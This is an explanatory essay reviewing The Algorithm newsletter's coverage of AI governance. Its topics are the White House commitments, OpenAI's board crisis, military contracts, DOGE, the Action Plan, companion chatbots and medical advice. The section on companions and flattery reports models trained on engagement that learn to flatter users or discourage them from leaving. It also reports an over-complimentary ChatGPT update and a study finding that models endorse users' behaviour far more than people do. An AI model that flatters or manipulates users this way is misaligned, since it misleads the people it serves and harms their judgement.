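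His executive order that October went further, using a law meant for national emergencies to make developers share some safety test results with the government. In *Three things to know about the White House’s executive order on AI*, a regular magazine article, Heikkilä and her colleague Tate Ryan-Mosley noted that the order was vague about enforcement and that a future president could overturn it at any time. Glover records in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI* that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

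On the first anniversary of the commitments, Heikkilä asked the companies what they had done. In her article for the magazine, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (July 2024), she credited them with doing more red-teaming and working on watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture or text as machine-made. But experts told her this was still far from good governance or protection of people's rights. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, said it was unclear whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

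That is hard to learn from the companies themselves, which have an incentive to describe their work generously. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same time, drew on the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman and called the companies' adherence "patchy". Bommasani and others later scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was about half of the maximum, and most companies got zero for protecting their models from theft. A company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it, but the public can't rely on promises that outsiders can't check.

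Heikkilä clearly preferred binding rules. In the longer article that accompanied her December 2023 edition, she wrote that technology companies love to talk about ethics, but often cut their responsible AI teams first in layoffs and can change their policies whenever they like. Three weeks earlier, she had told subscribers about a recent example, Meta, which was reportedly breaking up its responsible AI team. Hao had investigated that team's narrow remit when the company was still called Facebook.

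The European delay weakens her argument a little, because legislators can also go back on their word. But they need a public proposal and several votes to do it, while Meta needed only an internal decision. The two approaches also overlap more than she suggested. Companies can show that they meet the EU's rules for general-purpose models by signing a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

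### OpenAI's board and its safety staff

OpenAI had gone beyond promises by putting a non-profit board in control of the company, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In theory, the board could stop a dangerous or dishonest chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Heikkilä and Will Douglas Heaven's *What's next for OpenAI* went out the following Monday. By then Microsoft had hired Altman, and more than 500 employees were threatening to follow him. It began "OpenAI, are you okay, babe?" and explained the confusing weekend clearly. The reporters thought OpenAI might slow down or even stop releasing products under its new interim head, Emmett Shear, who had said he favoured slower development. They considered Microsoft the winner and saw a widening rift between people who feared a catastrophe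 and people who found such talk a ridiculous distraction.

Nobody could have known on Monday that OpenAI would agree to take Altman back by the end of the next day and go on releasing products as fast as before. Calling the firing an "AI-safety coup" was a more avoidable mistake. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not worries about product safety. OpenAI's new board oversaw that review, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, also later said that he had misled the board.

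Heikkilä and Heaven did not explain the non-profit structure, so subscribers could not see that an experiment in self-regulation was failing. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the money and talent that employees and Microsoft had turned out to matter more. The edition also did not mention that France, Germany and Italy were proposing codes of conduct for such companies that same weekend.

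A week later, Heikkilä noted drily that OpenAI had replaced the only two women on its board with white men. She gave most of the edition to a rumour that researchers had alarmed colleagues with a model called Q*, which could do grade-school mathematics. Her experts doubted that it was a big step, and in the web version she wrote that solving such problems "doesn't signal the birth of a superintelligence". That was true of Q*. But Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh also told her that the right architectures for reliable mathematics might not exist yet, and later results made this look too pessimistic. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which reportedly grew out of the same project, and by July 2025 its systems were performing at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

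The newsletter seems to have said little about the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that about half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

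Heikkilä touched on OpenAI's safety record that June in MIT Technology Review's *What I learned from the UN’s “AI for Good” summit* (2024), where she found Altman vague on the subject when he spoke at the summit. Her other complaints were about the environment, gender bias, social media addiction and the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries.

She may have left out the departures because the people leaving worried about superintelligence, which she did not think urgent. But those people had useful evidence for her case against self-regulation. In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, OpenAI publicly promised Sutskever and Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it, and OpenAI faced no penalty.

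## James O'Donnell on AI in war, government and private life

When O'Donnell took over the newsletter, the companies Heikkilä had covered were finding new kinds of customers. The US armed forces were buying their models, the second Trump administration wanted to use AI across the federal government, and millions of people were treating chatbots as friends or doctors. O'Donnell often asked who checks that an AI system works before people depend on it.

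### OpenAI and the armed forces

His main report on OpenAI's military work, *OpenAI's new defense contract completes its military pivot* (December 2024), was a magazine article rather than an edition of the newsletter. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules prohibited using its models for weapons development or for "military and warfare". The company then dropped the general military ban but still forbade using its models to develop weapons or hurt anyone. By October it was arguing publicly that AI could help democracies deter their enemies. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and missiles, to help American and allied forces defend themselves against drone attacks.

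Others had noticed the change too. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) had pointed out in October that OpenAI's new security chief came from Palantir, a data company with many military contracts.

O'Donnell faulted OpenAI for abandoning its own rule. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told him that the partnership fit the company's policies because it would only protect American personnel and facilities and did not involve systems designed to harm others. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that defensive weapons are still weapons and an army can use them to attack.

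O'Donnell was right about where OpenAI was heading, but he slightly overstated what was known when he wrote that its technology would go directly onto the battlefield. The two companies had agreed to build something but had disclosed few details. Later contracts strengthened his case. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI $200 million to develop prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI wins US$200mil contract with US military* (2025). OpenAI's announcement emphasised health care for service members and defence against hackers.

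Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, hours after publicly backing Anthropic, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the department, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

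In *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, which went online on April 15, 2025, O'Donnell looked at how troops were using language models. He called this the second phase because the Pentagon had been using older kinds of AI since 2017, for instance to find objects in drone footage. He had interviewed two Marines who spent much of 2024 deployed in the Pacific, where they used a chatbot to search and summarise intelligence, including foreign news reports. The company Vannevar Labs made the software, which ran partly on models from OpenAI and Microsoft.

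Military officials usually answer worries about such tools by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves whatever the machine suggests. Khlaaf told O'Donnell that this does not always help. If a model bases its conclusion on thousands of pieces of data, nobody can go through them all to see whether it made a mistake. Trying to do so would use up the time the tool was supposed to save, and without that check the officer is approving the result on trust.

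O'Donnell also wrote that a summary of many unclassified documents can reveal something secret, and that the military had no good way of deciding how to classify such a summary. He added that it was unclear how far up the chain of command AI's advice should go. He cited a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that AI could help commanders make decisions faster, but only if they understood its limits.

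Supporters of military AI told O'Donnell it would make strikes more accurate and kill fewer civilians, while many human rights groups expected the opposite. One of the Marines said they still had to validate their sources. Independent testing could establish how often the chatbot was wrong, which neither the Marines' experience nor the experts' warnings show.

Two months later, in *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (June 10), O'Donnell reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was halving the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and replacing its head. Congress had set up the office in the 1980s after complaints that weapons did not work as advertised. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who teaches engineering at George Mason University, described it to him as the last gate before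 a new system reaches the field. O'Donnell blamed Hegseth and pointed out that defence technology companies with close ties to the administration stood to gain from weaker checks on their claims.

Hegseth answered that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed down the delivery of weapons, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His order cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million per job cut, so most of the savings would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors or the tests themselves.

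The armed services still do some of their own testing after the order, but a service that wants a new weapon has a reason to be lenient, which is why Congress wanted a separate office. In October two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)). O'Donnell's warning was reasonable, though in June he could not yet point to an unsafe system that had got through testing.

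### The Trump administration's use and regulation of AI

O'Donnell also wrote about civilian government. His February 2025 edition, *Can AI help DOGE slash government budgets? It's complex*, was about DOGE, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led for President Trump. DOGE had entered several federal agencies and started building AI models on their data, and a judge had already blocked its access to Treasury systems. A White House spokesperson said the aim was to cut "waste, fraud, and abuse".

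O'Donnell said these words covered very different things, from payments the government makes by mistake to lawful spending that somebody in power dislikes. AI can help with mistakes and fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis, an economist at Boston University, studies how algorithms might catch fraudulent health care claims by picking out unusual ones for investigators. But no algorithm can decide whether the country should pay for foreign aid, and many of DOGE's most prominent cuts involved that kind of decision.

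DOGE's later work showed why the distinction was useful. In June 2025 ProPublica reported on a DOGE program that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program sometimes valued a contract worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The engineer who wrote it admitted that it made mistakes and said nobody should simply do what it recommended. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

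*DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, warned against concluding from DOGE's failures that governments should avoid AI. About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and software could do a preliminary review of applicants' documents. AI could also do routine work for immigration judges, who have millions of cases waiting. The essay largely agrees with O'Donnell's edition, since both treat the aims of the people in charge as more important than the software.

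In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommendations. Most coverage focused on data centres and Trump's campaign against "woke" AI. O'Donnell's July 29 edition, *What you may have missed about Trump's AI Action Plan*, covered less noticed parts, including a call to review the Federal Trade Commission's past actions against AI companies. Under President Biden, the commission had pursued companies that exaggerated what their products could do, and O'Donnell warned that the administration might try to undo some of those cases. In December the commission did undo one, cancelling its order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The commission's new leaders said the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

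O'Donnell also thought the administration was inconsistent. In the plan, it promised action against malicious deepfakes, but days earlier Trump had shared an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested. The administration also expected AI to speed up science while it was cutting research funding.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the plan as part of a competition with China. "We want the United States to win that race," he told reporters, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump Releases His All-American Action Plan for AI*. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries a great deal about extinction from AI, defended it in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, where he found the actual proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". O'Donnell was too sweeping when he told subscribers that the plan contained little about making AI safer, apart from the section on deepfakes.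 It also included work on evaluating advanced models and on understanding how they operate.

He only briefly covered the fight over state AI laws in that edition, though it probably mattered more than anything else in the plan. In May the House of Representatives had voted to stop states enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies had lobbied for federal protection from state rules, and OpenAI had made this a main point of its March submission to the White House, according to Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan*. The companies argued that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow them down, which is a fair complaint, especially from small companies. But Congress had no national law ready to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1.

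The Action Plan revived the idea in a milder form by proposing to withhold federal money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court. Heikkilä had preferred laws to companies' promises, and in 2025 state legislatures were the only ones in the United States passing many AI laws.

### AI companions, flattery and medical advice

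Some of those state laws concerned AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. O'Donnell made his case against the companies that make these chatbots in *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction, and lawmakers are taking aim* (April 8, 2025). At the time, Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had killed himself after a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, was suing the company and was about to appear with California state senator Steve Padilla to promote a bill to protect children.

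O'Donnell argued that AI companions could be more addictive than social media. Social networks keep people coming back by offering them other people's approval, whereas a companion provides approval itself, at any hour and for as long as the user wants. Developers improve such models by rewarding them for meeting a goal. If the goal is to keep the user talking, the model may learn to flatter people or discourage them from leaving.

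Much of this came from a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere. It reported that Character.AI received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google's estimated search volume, and that people talked to companions for four times as long as to ChatGPT. These figures show that many people used companions heavily, but not that they were addicted, because a lonely person might spend two hours a day with a chatbot and be better off for it.

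The evidence on flattery is stronger. Later that April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively complimentary, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. In October, Cheng (2025) and her co-authors reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to produce models that flatter, even if nobody there intends it.

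Chatbots can also help people. That March, O'Donnell reported on the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, built by a team at Dartmouth College. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. But the Dartmouth researchers had written their own training examples based on established therapy, and they monitored the conversations. Few commercial companion chatbots are trained or monitored in a similar way.

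By autumn, politicians were responding. O'Donnell's September 16 edition, *The looming crackdown on AI companionship*, covered a week in which California's legislature passed Padilla's bill, SB 243, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about their companion chatbots. In an interview that week, Altman said OpenAI might call the authorities if a young user talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. O'Donnell judged that the companies had made chatbots that behave like caring people but had not accepted the standards we expect of real carers.

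Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) called the law one of the first attempts to deal with relationships between people and chatbots, and said that federal policy had "effectively abandoned the field to market forces". The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either, because its rules on emotion recognition apply to biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not to what a person types to a chatbot.

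Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he thought it might end up banning children from using chatbots altogether. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the industry-supported think tank behind the disputed estimate of the AI Act's costs, made a similar objection in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025). It argued that bans would stop young people using chatbots for legitimate purposes, force companies to check everyone's age and often cover general chatbots as well as companions, and it preferred parental controls. Its point about age checks is good, because a site can't identify children without asking adults for proof too. But parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot. Character.AI itself announced in late October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with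 its characters.

In a column that month, *Why AI should be able to hang up on you*, O'Donnell proposed that chatbots end conversations that were feeding a user's delusions or making a crisis worse. He cited psychiatrists at King's College London who had examined more than a dozen cases of people developing delusions while talking to chatbots, including some people with no history of mental illness. OpenAI told him that experts had said it might be better to keep talking, and that ChatGPT already reminded people to take breaks. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, told him that abruptly cutting off somebody who had become dependent could be dangerous. O'Donnell acknowledged this but still thought the companies should try. His proposal is worth testing, but he had no evidence that it would help.

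He had better data for his reporting on medical advice. In a July article published outside the newsletter, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, he described research led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford, who put 500 health questions to 15 models released since 2022. More than 26% of the answers from 2022 models included a medical disclaimer, compared with fewer than 1% from 2025 models. OpenAI would not say whether it had reduced the warnings on purpose, and referred him to its terms of service, where it tells users not to rely on ChatGPT for diagnosis.

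OpenAI has since made a fuller case for using ChatGPT for health questions. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. It also describes how Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to gather studies that helped him overturn an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company says more than 260 physicians help it assess the answers, and that newer models are better at recognising urgent cases.

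However, good answers to well-written questions don't guarantee good advice. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a trial in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions when researchers gave them complete medical scenarios. When members of the public described the same scenarios in their own words, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for people using a search engine. The participants often left out information that the chatbot needed. The trial used 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, it suggests that disclaimers were not the main problem, because a disclaimer would not have given the chatbot the missing information.

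### Safety disputes and existential risk

None of these six editions is about a safety dispute inside an AI company, and O'Donnell doesn't argue in any of them about whether AI might cause human extinction. The September edition comes closest. He began it by listing alarms people had raised about AI, including "rogue superintelligence", mass unemployment and environmental damage. He then wrote that a different danger, children's unhealthy attachments to chatbots, was bringing AI safety from the "academic fringe" to regulators' attention.

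This is a claim about politics, and he did not say the older fears were foolish. Heikkilä had argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, whereas O'Donnell mentioned extinction only briefly. But "academic fringe" was a poor description of a worry that the heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed in 2023. Regulators were also acting on both kinds of danger. In the same week that California's legislature passed SB 243, it passed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents.

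The magazine covered the subject more directly in ordinary articles, sometimes with open scorn. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, called a machine smarter than people at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The article appeared three months after AI's gold-medal results in mathematics. Heaven was right that companies use the term AGI loosely, but that does not make the progress imaginary. In December the magazine also ran Garrison Lovely's *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, in which several of the worried researchers explained why they had not changed their minds.

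The Algorithm continued in 2026, and in March O'Donnell devoted an edition to where the US military might use OpenAI's technology in Iran.
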